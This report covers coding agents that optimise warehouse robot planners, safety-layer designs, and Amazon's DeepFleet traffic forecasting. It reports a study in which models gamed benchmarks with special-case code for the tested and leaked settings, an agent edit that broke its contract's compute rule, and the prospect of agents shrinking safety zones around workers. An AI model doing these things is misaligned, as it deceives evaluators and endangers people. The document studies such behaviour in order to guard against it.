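The agents were scored only on throughput. The team put everything else it wanted in a written task contract. The contract let the agents change any of the planner's logic, including how it assigned tasks and chose goals, but set rules for those changes. Software enforced some of the rules, and the rest were only instructions.

| Rule in the contract | What backed it up |
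|---|---|
| Don't change the map, the flow of tasks or the benchmark program | The evaluation computer overwrote these files |
| Don't fabricate results | The grader recomputed throughput from the completed tasks |
| Robots must not collide or swap places | The simulator checked every move |
| No shortcuts for particular seeds, tasks or maps | Hidden seeds, and a later reading of the code |
| Submit every finished candidate for scoring | An instruction, plus a record of every saved version |
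| Treat changes below 0.03 tasks per step as noise | An instruction |
| Accept clearly longer computing time only for a gain of about 0.1 | An instruction |

An agent could test its planner on ten public seeds and study detailed traces of what each robot did. The official evaluation used ten hidden seeds and returned only summary figures, so an agent would have gained nothing by tailoring its code to the public task sequences.

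The noise threshold was necessary because the same planner's score varied between evaluations. Six official evaluations of the unmodified planner gave scores from 1.198 to 1.249, so an apparent gain of 0.02 from an edit could have been noise. One cause of the variation was that other programs running on the same computer affected how much searching the planner could do in a second.

Agents had to submit every candidate that compiled, produced valid output and changed the planner's behavior, even if their own tests had shown a loss. Without this rule, an agent could have left out its failures, and nobody would have known how many attempts it had made to get a good score.

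### Gains of 22 to 60 percent

All six campaigns improved the planner. In the table, "papers" means the agent had to cite one of the summaries, and "open" means it could use any source.

| Model and source of ideas | Best score on hidden seeds | Gain on hidden seeds | Gain on fresh seeds | Planner seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified planner | 1.230 | – | – | 1.8–3.8 |
| Opus 5.5, papers | 1.973 | 60% | 63% | 21.2 |
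| Opus 5.5, open | 1.875 | 52% | 55% | 189.9 |
| Fable 5.1, papers | 1.884 | 53% | 54% | 11.3 |
| Fable 5.1, open | 1.758 | 43% | 44% | 94.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, papers | 1.500 | 22% | 22% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, papers | 1.498 | 22% | 24% | 342.1 |

Each combination had only one campaign, and the models ran in different software, so this is weak evidence about which model is better.

The best of 100 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

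By a rough calculation, luck could explain only a small part of the 22% gain in the warehouse. The spread of the six baseline scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.02. The best of 100 equally good planners would then score about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.05, above their average. Trying 100 useless edits would therefore probably have produced an apparent gain of about 4% over the baseline.

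This estimate doesn't account for the chance that a planner happens to suit the ten hidden seeds, so Tang and colleagues ran each campaign's best version on 20 fresh seeds. Every version beat the unmodified planner on all 20. Their scores were 0.001 to 0.024 lower than on the hidden seeds, but the unmodified planner, which had not been selected for its score, also dropped by 0.021, so the fresh seeds may have been slightly harder.

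The check confirms each campaign's total gain but not the gains from individual edits. Across the six campaigns, 102 edits set a new best score, but only 27 beat the previous best by more than the noise threshold. Some of the other 75 probably helped, but their scores aren't enough to tell which.

### The corridor-exit rule

On this floor, 470 of the 691 free squares are in corridors one robot wide. Agents in three of the campaigns independently identified these corridors as the bottleneck. One agent noted from its traces that corridor entrances were occupied 89% of the time.

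The fix they found changes how robots give way. The planner chooses moves using priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT). As *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) explains, every robot has a priority, and robots reserve their next squares in order of priority. If a robot tries to reserve a square occupied by a lower-priority robot, the lower-priority robot inherits the higher priority and must move. If it can't, the first robot must choose another move.

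This works badly in a narrow aisle. Suppose robot A has picked up a case deep in the aisle and needs to leave, while robot B is coming in with a higher priority. B claims A's square, and A can make way only by moving deeper into the aisle. A stays inside longer as more robots enter.

The version of the rule that Opus 5.5 wrote in its open campaign has four steps:

1. When the planner starts, it marks every square with at most two free neighbors and groups adjacent marked squares into corridors.
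2. At the start of each planning call, it looks for robots that are inside a corridor and have a goal outside it. It skips robots that are already at their goals or in the middle of a pickup or delivery.
3. It adds 10 to the priority of each robot it finds.
4. It sorts the robots again, so that those leaving corridors choose their moves first.

Robot A now claims robot B's square, and B has to back out. The edit added 45 lines to the planner and removed 2. The score rose about 11%, from 1.238 to 1.380, on the campaign's second evaluation.

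*Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem* (2022) had already extended PIBT with temporary priorities so that robots could use branching dead-end paths without deadlock, but the agents worked out where this floor needed such a rule.

The same three campaigns also changed task assignment to penalize pickups and deliveries behind occupied corridor squares, which added 0.12 to 0.28 tasks per step. Together, the two rules account for 28% to 67% of the gain in those campaigns. Both rules raise the score by removing real traffic jams, unlike the simulated car that raised its score by parking on the ramp and causing a jam.

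### Cheating and overfitting

Tang and colleagues read all 102 record-setting edits and found no cheating. They found no edit that hard-coded a seed, a coordinate or the map, or that changed the simulator's collision check.

That was not guaranteed. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had language models speed up graphics-processor programs and kept each version that scored better. Gallego never asked the models to cheat. Of 53 programs that beat the original in testing, 16 failed to improve on it under settings the search had not used. One model wrote a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". Its program ran eight times faster than the original on the tested settings and 10% slower on the others. When the task description accidentally revealed the held-out setting, some models wrote special code for that too.

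Gallego sorts the failures into gamed, overfit and benign. An overfit program relies on a pattern that happens to hold in the test, but it contains no trick aimed at the test. In a benign case, the improvement is real, but the new setting leaves no room for it to show. This distinction helps explain what happened when Tang and colleagues changed the warehouse.

They ran the six final planners, without further tuning, in seven altered versions of the warehouse. Most of the gains carried over. On a different layout, which also had narrow aisles, the planners kept 57% to 91% of their original gain in tasks per step. With 150 robots they kept 64% to 110%. With 60 robots they kept only 25% to 43%, presumably because a smaller fleet has fewer jams to clear. Relative gains also held up when robots could carry only one case and when pickups and deliveries took 2 or 8 steps.

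The exception was a change in demand. When 80% of tasks were outbound, most deliveries had to go through the eight station lanes. The four planners written by Opus and Fable then beat the original by only 3% to 10%, and the two written by GPT models completed 6% fewer tasks than it did.

Part of the gain may have disappeared because the station lanes were already nearly full, which would have left any planner little room to improve. That can't explain the 6% losses, though, because the original planner did better under the same conditions. Those losses look like overfitting to a balanced flow of goods. Tang and colleagues conclude that a new demand mix calls for a new campaign, and running one on outbound-heavy demand would show how much improvement was available there.

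The hidden seeds could not have revealed this problem because they changed which tasks arrived and when, but the chance that a task was outbound was always 50%. A real site might receive goods in the morning and ship them in the afternoon, so its planner would spend much of the day in conditions it wasn't tuned for.

Reading the code would probably not have revealed the loss of throughput either, because the planners that lost throughput had the more general-looking code. The team graded each record-setting edit by how closely it was tied to the site. Of the 25 edits by GPT models, 23 got the most general grade. Only 12 of the 77 edits by Opus and Fable did, and most of the 77 contained constants tuned to the layout.

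### Costs that the score left out

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol reached almost the same throughput, but Sol's planner used 342 seconds of computing time per run and Luna's used 3. The score counted only completed tasks, so it did not reflect this difference. Similarly, the open Opus planner and the Fable planner based on papers had nearly the same gain on fresh seeds, although the Opus one used 17 times as much computing time.

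It was acceptable for the planner to use more time, since the original left over 99% of its allowance unused. But the contract told agents to accept a clear increase in computing time only for a gain of about 0.1. Sol's last record-setting edit raised the score by 0.008, well within the noise, and multiplied planner time by 87, to 112 times its baseline. The contract's rule applied to this edit, but neither the score nor any automatic check enforced it. Tang and colleagues recommend grading computing time in future and suggest stopping after about 20 evaluations, by which point the Opus and Fable campaigns had made 65% to 86% of their final gains.

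The team did not measure task delay, energy use or robot wear, but throughput gives a rough estimate of average delay. By Little's law, with 200 tasks always open, the average time from a task's release to its completion is about 200 divided by throughput over a long run. That gives 163 steps for the original planner and 101 for the best new one, though these figures are rough because a 400-step run is short.

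Throughput can stay high while some tasks are repeatedly passed over, as the far orders were, so high throughput doesn't mean the longest delay is short. The rule that penalizes tasks behind occupied squares makes this more likely, but the published figures don't show whether it happened.

Recording outcomes for individual robots need not be hard. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) trained planners on throughput alone and then recorded what happened to each of 10,000 robots. On a warehouse map, every robot completed at least six tasks, and the typical robot never stood still for more than three steps in a row. On a street map of Berlin, 0.6% of robots completed no task in 2,500 steps, and most of those kept moving but never reached a goal. Whether a throughput objective leaves some robots unproductive can therefore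 depend on the map. But each robot had a fixed list of goals, so the results don't show whether a planner that chooses its own tasks would neglect some of them.

Energy use and wear could have risen or fallen. The corridor-exit rule makes some robots reverse out of aisles, which adds driving, but it also shortens jams and may reduce the driving per completed task.

### Can experts review what the agents wrote?

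Tang and colleagues argue that engineers can check these planners before real robots run them. The final patches (the complete sets of changes) contain about 700 to 2,400 lines, which is modest next to a 9,000-line planner. Each patch is a chain of 13 to 49 separately scored versions, and the median record-setting edit changed 27 lines. Of the 24 record-setting edits in the best campaign, 7 only adjusted a constant and 10 were local cost or priority rules that an expert could verify from first principles. The other 7 needed careful review.

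The corridor-exit rule supports their case. A reader can confirm in a few minutes that it boosts only robots leaving a corridor. The reader might also notice that a square in the corner of an open area has just two neighbors, so the code treats it as a tiny corridor. This is probably harmless, but it's the kind of detail a reader couldn't learn from a throughput score.

Review also found more serious problems. In the open Opus planner, one part could simulate possible moves for up to 880 milliseconds before the main search began with its own one-second limit. A call could therefore take almost 1.9 seconds, although the contract allowed one second. In another edit, the planner scored a set of moves and then redrew the random numbers that break ties, so the robots might carry out different moves from the ones it had scored. Some formulas were valid only if robots carried exactly two cases.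 About a quarter of the lines added in the best campaign were dead code.

These findings show that review is useful, but they weaken the argument that small edits are easy to review. The time-limit problem comes from two pieces of code that each look reasonable alone, so a reviewer approving one 27-line change at a time could easily miss it. Although adjusted constants are the easiest edits to read, they may be the hardest to judge, because nothing in the code shows whether a priority boost should be 10 or 5.

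Experiments on code review give the argument only partial support. di Biase et al. (2019) report that splitting a change into smaller parts led reviewers to raise fewer false alarms but not to find more defects. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects judged AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches.

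Operators with many sites may want another AI model to do the review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 55 faulty patches that had passed a standard set of tests but failed stricter ones. Each model accepted at least 45% of the patches at every effort setting, although for 32 of them the stricter tests may have required more than the original request did. Tang and colleagues also used a language model to help read the agents' code. They checked its key findings against the source themselves, which protects against false alarms but not against problems the model missed.

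## A warehouse planner that keeps safety outside the objective

Reviewers have less to check if the code that prevents accidents is separate from the code that raises throughput. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* describes a planner built this way. Coding agents wrote it for simulated KNAPP warehouses (KNAPP is an Austrian maker of warehouse automation). It completed 59% more orders per hour than KNAPP's own commercial planner on the one site where KNAPP had tuned that planner.

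The researchers, some of whom work at KNAPP, gave the agents throughput as the objective. Unlike the agents that Tang and colleagues studied, these started from a design specification rather than a working planner. Its central requirement was that the planner provably complete every goal it accepted, in finite time, unless somebody withdrew or replaced that goal. The agents could choose the method. OpenAI's Codex models did most of the work, which took 178 hours and cost about $4,800.

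### A layer that proposes and a layer that commits

The simulated robots carry goods between storage columns and picking stations. They drive along lanes, turn on the spot and rise to reach the upper storage locations. A wide robot can swing into the next lane while turning, which a grid of squares can't represent, so the planner uses the three-dimensional volume each motion sweeps through.

The planner, Core-Graph-Anchored Routing (CGAR), has a throughput layer that proposes short paths for each robot, such as the first part of its shortest route or a push that moves a blocking robot aside. The planner's safety layer commits a path only if it passes a set of checks. Robots never act on rejected proposals, so a bad proposal can waste time but can't cause a collision.

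This follows the Simplex architecture, an older design for control systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it as pairing a high-performance controller with a trusted fallback, with a decision module that switches to the fallback when the first controller's actions may be unsafe. CGAR mostly filters individual moves, and switches the whole fleet to the fallback only when a goal has waited too long.

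### The checks on every move

CGAR runs two collision checks on each proposed path:

- the path's volume must not overlap the volume of any other path in progress;
- it must not overlap any robot that is standing still.

Neither check involves time. The usual rules of multi-agent path finding apply step by step, so a robot that runs late can turn a valid plan into a collision. CGAR keeps the whole volume reserved until the robot has finished its path, so a delay does no harm. But other robots can't use any of that volume, even the part the robot has already left. This is probably one reason the committed paths are short.

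The two checks don't prevent deadlock, so at startup CGAR also picks a set of floor positions, called core nodes, and links them by fixed paths. Robots can stand on all the core nodes at once without touching, and there is at least one more core node than robots. Once every robot is on a core node, the planner can bring any robot to any core node by shifting robots into empty nodes, as in a sliding puzzle.

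Suppose four core nodes A, B, C and D form a ring, with robots on B, C and D. The robot on B needs to reach C. The robot on D moves to A, the one on C moves to D, and the one on B can then move to C. With n robots, advancing a robot one node this way takes at most n moves.

The safety layer keeps the fleet able to return to this arrangement. It always stores a recovery plan, a series of collision-free steps that brings every robot back to a core node. Before committing new paths, CGAR looks for a recovery plan that starts from where the robots will stand afterwards, and tests it by simulating every step. If it finds no plan that works, it drops proposed paths until it finds one. Because the search has a limit, it can miss a working plan and reject a harmless move, which slightly reduces throughput.

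Testing each recovery plan as it is produced removes the need to prove in advance that the search always produces good ones. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) had already replaced advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation, and one of its two case studies involved coordinating a group of robots.

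### The fallback for the oldest goal

A fleet that can always return to its core nodes could still shuffle about without delivering anything. CGAR therefore gives every new goal a numbered ticket and puts the robot with the oldest unfinished goal first. If that goal is still unfinished D seconds after becoming the oldest, where D is a setting, CGAR pauses normal routing and does the following:

1. It waits until all motions under way have finished.
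2. It carries out the recovery plan, so that every robot stands on a core node.
3. It moves the robot with the oldest goal from core node to core node, shifting the others out of its way.
4. It sends that robot from a core node near its goal to the goal itself, and keeps the path back free.

According to the paper's theorem, if certain assumptions hold, robots never collide, a recovery plan exists at every decision, and the fleet completes every goal in finite time unless the dispatcher (the part that hands out orders) withdraws or replaces it.

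| Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|
| Robots on different core nodes don't touch | Checked at startup |
| A path between two core nodes stays clear of all the others | Checked at startup |
| Every core node is reachable from every other | Checked at startup |
| There are more core nodes than robots | Checked at startup |
| Robots can make room for an advancing robot without crossing the node it stands on | Checked at startup |
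| The robots start apart, with a recovery plan available | Assumed |
| Every motion and every loading or unloading finishes eventually | Assumed |
| A robot can reach each goal from some core node, and return, without disturbing robots on the others | True of every goal on four of the six sites |
| The software carries out its checks correctly | Assumed |

The main test site is one of the two exceptions. Sixteen of its storage positions are reachable only if one or two more core nodes are empty. The paper explains that the planner can clear those nodes first, but the proof leaves this case out.

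This guarantee is stronger than those discussed earlier for simpler planners. The proof for a nearest-task-first rule required new tasks to stop arriving, while CGAR's holds even if orders keep coming. Each robot has only one goal at a time and new goals get higher ticket numbers, so at most n − 1 goals can be ahead of any accepted one. The older planner PIBT also eventually brings its top-priority robot to its goal, but *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) notes that this requires a map where every location lies on a cycle, which rules out dead-end aisles.

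A finite time can still be very long. The main site has 65 robots and so needs at least 66 core nodes. With exactly 66, the proof allows up to 65 advances of up to 65 moves each, or 4,225 consecutive moves, to bring a single robot near its goal. The throughput figures show no sign of such delays, but an operator can't derive a delivery time from the theorem.

### From almost no orders to 775 an hour

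The first version of CGAR enforced the guarantee so rigidly that robots moved almost one at a time. It met the specification but completed almost no orders. The agents then raised throughput in stages on the main test site.

| Version | Orders per hour |
|---|---|
| Robots move almost one at a time | Almost 0 |
| Several robots move at once if a way back remains | About 350 |
| Steadier decisions about which robots may enter a lane | About 440 |
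| Robots commit to routes, and queues release them fairly | 631 |
| Better yielding over long distances and better choice of orders | 775 |
| KNAPP's tuned commercial planner, for comparison | 488 |

The jump to 350 came from a less restrictive safety check, and later gains came mostly from better routing on top of it. Throughput stayed at about 445 for a while because robots took detours around corridors that were about to clear. Newer models solved this by letting a robot wait when the robot blocking it had already committed to leaving. Anyone who had stopped the search at 440 would have concluded that the guarantee reduced throughput by about 10% compared with the commercial planner.

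The final comparison covers eight pairs of two-hour runs, in which both planners had the same starting positions and orders. CGAR averaged 775 orders per hour with a standard deviation of 25, and the commercial planner averaged 488 with a standard deviation of 52. The gap is far too large to be noise, but all the runs were simulated, and the agents had developed CGAR on this same site.

On the other five sites, CGAR's lead says much less.

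| Site | Robots | KNAPP's planner, orders per hour | CGAR, orders per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tuned) | 65 | 488 | 775 |
| 2 | 17 | 127 | 279 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 135 |
| 4 | 19 | 80 | 269 |
| 5 | 13 | 28 | 191 |
| 6 | 32 | 257 | 305 |

KNAPP's planner depends on engineers to set lane directions, travel costs and stopping rules by hand for each floor, and nobody had done this for sites 2 to 6. CGAR's more than sevenfold lead on site 3 mainly shows how badly KNAPP's planner runs without this tuning. On site 6, CGAR leads by only 19%, and KNAPP's planner would quite possibly win there if it were tuned.

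These six sites do show that CGAR works on different floors without adjustment, which would be very useful to an operator with dozens of warehouses. It completed between 9.5 and 16.9 orders per robot per hour on the six sites, and 17.0 on an invented seventh layout.

### What a safety layer costs

The agents developed both of CGAR's layers together, so its results don't show how the safety layer alone affects throughput. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested that effect more directly by adding a separate guard to existing planners.

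Their floors have one-way aisles, and each stretch between two crossings has room for at least two vehicles. A deadlock forms when every stretch in a ring is full and the front vehicle in each needs to enter the next. Eight vehicles around a single block are enough to cause one. Before a vehicle takes the last place in a stretch, the guard looks up where the front vehicle there is heading, then where the front vehicle in that next stretch is heading, and so on. If this chain runs through full stretches back to where it started, the guard refuses the move, which leaves the ring the one free place it needs to keep moving.

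Three standard planners running alone deadlocked in 80 of 126 simulated runs. Inside OpenRing, the same planners did not deadlock in any run. The guard accounts for only part of this difference, because OpenRing also changes how vehicles follow the plan. Without OpenRing, vehicles had to pass through each crossing in a fixed order, so one late vehicle could hold up the rest even when there was room. OpenRing lets that order expire after ten seconds. In tests with heavily disturbed traffic, 2 of 12 runs deadlocked when only the guard was removed, and 3 did when the time limit was removed as well.

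Lin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on traffic. If vehicles may stop at any moment and must never get stuck inside a crossing, then the flow λ through a stretch satisfies

λ ≤ B/T,

where B is the number of vehicles the stretch can hold and T is the shortest time a vehicle needs to drive through it. A stretch with two places and a ten-second drive can carry at most 12 vehicles a minute. A planner can exceed this only by relying on vehicles to keep to their predicted timing, by letting them wait inside crossings, or by taking back moves that have already begun.

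On an idealized floor where nothing runs late, the guard reduced deliveries only slightly. OpenRing delivered 98.9% of arriving vehicles, against 99.1% for the same planner without the guard and 99.8% for PIBT. When vehicles stopped at random and position reports came in late, OpenRing delivered more than the unguarded planner in all 12 paired runs. The guard refused under 2% of moves in the main tests.

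OpenRing covers a kind of failure that CGAR does not, since traffic keeps moving even if the planner shuts down. But Lin and colleagues state that their guarantees hold "for the floor, not for each AGV" (automated guided vehicle), so one vehicle could wait indefinitely while the others drive past. CGAR's tickets prevent this for goals it has accepted.

### Orders that are still in the pool

About 1,800 orders arrive per hour in the KNAPP simulations, and CGAR completes 775 an hour on the main site. The backlog therefore grows by about 1,025 orders an hour, and after a two-hour run about 2,050 of 3,600 orders are unfinished. Nearly all of these are still in the pool, since 65 robots can hold only 65 orders. The theorem doesn't apply to orders in the pool, because an order gets its first ticket only when the dispatcher assigns it to a robot.

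The dispatcher therefore decides which orders wait. If it always took the oldest order, an order that arrived one hour into the run would have about 1,025 others ahead of it and would wait about 1.3 hours (1,025/775). Waits would keep growing, but every order would eventually be completed. If the dispatcher instead picks whichever orders suit the traffic, the fleet can still complete 775 orders an hour, but an awkward order may never be picked.

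The paper says only that the dispatcher assigns orders by predicted lane congestion and trip duration. Its appendix details the rest of the algorithm but starts from goals already assigned and gives no rule for choosing among waiting orders. If the dispatcher favors short trips, CGAR could starve far orders, as in the near-and-far example. The published results don't include waiting times, which would show whether this happens.

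Two smaller gaps concern orders that have left the pool. An order usually has several stops, and each stop becomes a new goal with a new ticket, so a robot goes to the back of the line after every pickup. The dispatcher may also take an order away from a robot before the robot starts it. The guarantee excludes withdrawn goals, so it would not protect an order that the dispatcher kept assigning and withdrawing.

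A maximum waiting time would close these gaps, and it could be another constraint alongside the safety checks. It would work only if the fleet could keep up with demand. With 1,800 orders arriving and 775 leaving, no way of choosing orders can keep every wait under an hour, so the operator would have to turn customers away or buy more robots.

The study's other test did not protect waiting tasks. The League of Robot Runners is a competition in which simulated robots complete as many tasks as possible in a fixed time. The agents wrote a different planner for it and beat the better of the two top 2024 entries by 7% to 35%, depending on the number of robots. The largest gain came with 800 robots on a map with only 819 free squares. The dispatcher could choose any open task, and the rules did not require first-come, first-served order or any other fairness among tasks. With 800 robots, 1,200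 tasks were open at all times, so at least 400 had no robot, and a planner could leave the same 400 until the end without penalty.

### When a robot breaks down

CGAR's proof assumes that every motion eventually finishes. If a robot's motor fails halfway down a lane, the other robots won't hit it, because its path stays reserved. But eventually some goal will pass its deadline, and CGAR will pause normal routing and wait for all motions to finish, including the broken robot's, which never will. As the algorithm is written, one failed motor could leave all 65 robots safely stopped until somebody steps in.

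*When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) describes the most straightforward response to a breakdown as suspending every robot until the faulty one resumes, but looks for local repairs that leave most of the schedule intact. However, it considers only pauses of limited length, not lasting failures such as a dead motor. Similarly, OpenRing lets vehicles stop for any finite time before a crossing, but its guarantee doesn't cover a vehicle that breaks down inside one.

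Competitions have started to include such trouble. *League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!* (Chen, 2026) describes the latest round, in which robots may fail to move on time because of simulated mechanical or communication problems. The goal is still to complete as many tasks as possible.

In a real warehouse, a fault can cause a collision even when the plan rules it out. On July 16, 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, in southeast London, where the British company Ocado uses robots on a large storage grid to assemble grocery orders. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) confirms that a collision between three robots on the grid caused the fire, but doesn't explain why they collided. The planner may have sent them into one another, or a robot may have failed to follow a sound plan, so the fire isn't evidence against any particular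 routing method.

London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that about 800 staff left the building before the 15 fire engines arrived. Around 100 firefighters brought the fire under control by 2:17 the next morning. Nobody was hurt, and the damage covered less than 1% of the grid. Ocado credits fire protection measures, many of which it introduced after a 2019 safety review.

An earlier fire had prompted that review. Euronews (2021) reports that Ocado's warehouse in Andover burned to the ground in February 2019 after a faulty battery charger set fire to a robot's plastic lid. The fire did not require a collision, so even a perfect planner would not have prevented it. Ocado's remedy after Erith was also a hardware change. InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure* says the company upgraded to a new series of robots that, according to Ocado,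 will prevent a fire from starting for the same reasons.

### When a person walks onto the floor

CGAR's checks compare robots only with other robots, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a robot will stay away from a technician who has walked out to pick up a fallen box.

Amazon handles this case with a vest. According to Amazon, a worker who needs to enter the robots' area uses the vest to switch on an access path. Robots then slow down or change their route to avoid that area, and they stop if they get too close. The vest supplements the robots' own obstacle detection. Before the vest, workers marked the squares where they would be working by hand so that the traffic planner could route robots around them. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that Amazon had brought the vest to more than 25 sites and recorded over a million activations.

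The two reports describe how the vest works in the same way, but both rely on Amazon. The million activations show that workers use it, but not how many collisions it has prevented. Neither report compares accidents before and after the vest was introduced.

The vest also protects only people who wear it and switch it on. Fraunhofer's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* says that automated vehicles are expected to stop for a person they detect in their path, but that people still have the main burden of avoiding a collision.

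A planner like CGAR could cope fairly well when a robot has to stop for a worker. Its collision checks ignore timing, so the robot can wait as long as necessary without another robot running into it. Closing off an area is harder to handle. If the area contains a core node or a path between two core nodes, the stored recovery plan may no longer work, and the planner would have to check its assumptions again with the area removed from the map.

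Stopping for people also lowers throughput. A coding agent that gets credit only for completed orders would improve its score by shrinking the area in which robots slow down. The agents in the KNAPP study wrote both the safety layer and the throughput layer, so separating the layers wouldn't by itself prevent this. The operator would have to set the size of that area in code that the agents can't edit, as Tang and colleagues did with their simulator's collision rules.

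## Amazon's DeepFleet and what a model learns from past robot traffic

DeepFleet is a family of models that forecast robot traffic, which could help a planner steer robots around jams before they form. Amazon Robotics trained the models on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of Amazon's warehouse robots and described them in *DeepFleet* (2025). The models were trained only to predict what the robots did next, with no throughput target like those of the planners in the earlier cases.

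### Why forecast robots whose software is known

Amazon wrote the software that steers its robots, so it could in principle forecast traffic by running that software in a simulator. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains why the company wanted a learned model instead. Accurately simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing, and the fleet already uses all its available computing time to improve its plans. Amazon also hopes that once a model has learned how traffic flows, it can be adapted to other tasks, much as developers turned models that predict the next word into chatbots.

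Even a simulation that needed little compute would soon become inaccurate. In *Congestion Prediction for Large Fleets of Mobile Robots*, an earlier Amazon paper, Yu and Wolf point out that small uncertainties in how robots carry out their paths compound quickly, and that every intersection amplifies them. They consider it futile to simulate individual positions more than several seconds ahead. A learned model faces the same uncertainty, but it can still forecast coarser quantities, such as the expected delay in each part of the floor.

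### Four designs

The four DeepFleet designs differ mainly in how much of the floor they take in and how they represent it.

| Design | Input | Prediction | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot's last 5 states and actions, with the 30 nearest robots, 100 nearest floor markers and 100 nearest objects | That robot's next action | 97 million | 5 million |
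| Robot-floor | Each robot's last 10 states and actions, with one snapshot of the whole floor | Each robot's next action | 840 million | 700,000 |
| Image-floor | 60 seconds of the whole floor, as a series of images | The next image | 900 million | 3 million |
| Graph-floor | 4 seconds of the whole floor, as a network of linked locations | Each robot's next action and state | 13 million | 2 million |

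A robot's state is its position, heading, goal and whether it is carrying anything. Its possible actions are driving forward, turning, loading, unloading and waiting.

To forecast a full minute, each model predicts one step, treats the result as the new situation and repeats. In the robot-centric design, a fixed rule applies the predicted actions one robot at a time, and a robot waits if another has already reserved the space it needs. This rule prevents collisions in the forecast regardless of what the network has learned.

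### How accurate the forecasts were

Amazon Robotics tested the models on seven days of traffic from seven floors that it had left out of training. For each sample, the models forecast the next 60 seconds.

The team measured two kinds of error. Dynamic time warping aligns the predicted and actual paths in time as closely as possible, then averages the distance between them, so a prediction that has a robot taking the right route slightly late still scores well. Congestion delay error is the relative difference between the predicted and actual share of travel time that robots lose because they get in each other's way. That share is (t_total − t_free)/t_total, where t_free is how long the trips would take if robots could pass through each other. If robots lose 20% of their time and the model predicts 22%, the error is 10%.

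| Design | Position error, meters | State error | Timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.2% |

The robot-centric model did best on everything except the timing of loading and unloading. Its forecasts had nearly the right amount of congestion, even though its predicted paths were almost 9 meters off on average. That isn't enough for a planner, who needs to know which aisle will jam, because a forecast can get the total right and still put the jam in the wrong place.

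The team concluded that giving every robot a view of the whole floor is an inefficient use of parameters. This is plausible, since the small graph-floor model also performed nearly as well as the best model. But the robot-floor model had only about a seventh of the robot-centric model's training data, and the team acknowledges that differences in size make the models hard to compare directly. The results also lack a simple baseline, such as assuming that the next minute's delays will match the last minute's.

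The image-floor model failed badly, with robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next. Yu and Wolf had found the opposite ranking, with an image-based network beating three graph-based alternatives. The results probably differ because Yu and Wolf predicted a map of delays, which an image network handles well, while DeepFleet's version had to track individual robots that each filled a single pixel.

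Amazon Robotics then trained the robot-centric and graph-floor designs at several sizes. Larger models predicted better from the same amount of data. For the graph-floor design, the trend was regular enough for the team to estimate the best use of 10²² arithmetic operations of training: a model of about 1 billion parameters, roughly 80 times the size of the one in the table, trained on 6.6 million recorded floor episodes. The robot-centric models needed longer training before the team could make a similar estimate. These experiments measured prediction loss, so they don't show how much faster a warehouse would run with a larger model.

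### The 10 percent figure

Amazon announced DeepFleet in June 2025, along with its millionth robot, and promised that it would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that figure as an estimate of what the technology should achieve, and the DeepFleet paper contains no travel-time result. Amazon Science later wrote that DeepFleet could "already" help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, and that it increased "the efficiency of our robot deployments by 10%".

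Travel time and efficiency are different quantities. Suppose a robot spends half of each job driving and the other half loading, unloading and waiting at a workstation. Cutting its driving time by 10% shortens the job by 5%, so the robot can complete about 5% more jobs an hour. If the workstations are always busy, throughput may not rise at all.

Neither of Amazon's accounts gives the baseline, sites, period or method of measurement for the 10% figure, or makes clear whether it comes from working warehouses or a simulation. The Amazon Science article ends by describing congestion forecasts as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal, which fits poorly with its opening claim. The paper also treats warehouse applications as future work. Outsiders can't check the 10% figure or attribute it to any of the four designs, though it may be a real measurement.

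Yu and Wolf provide better evidence that forecasts can help. They simulated two sorting floors with 810 and 850 robots, using package data from real Amazon sites. In the baseline, each robot planned its own path assuming that future delays would match those of the last 10 seconds. They trained a network on traffic from these runs to predict the delay at every location in each of the next six 10-second windows. The planner then counted the predicted delays against each possible path.

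Throughput rose in all 14 scenarios, by 1.0% to 7.7% and by 4.4% on average, with ten random seeds per scenario. The forecasts also cut the error in estimated trip times from 14.7 seconds, when the estimates ignored other robots, to 7.6 seconds. Better estimates should help decide which robot gets which task, but Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* left that test to future research.

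### What Amazon has published since

No public measurement of how DeepFleet affects task assignment or deadlock appears to exist yet. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), an Amazon news post, lists DeepFleet among the company's recent breakthroughs. Amazon has also advertised for postdoctoral researchers to work on path planning and on ways to interpret the DeepFleet models.

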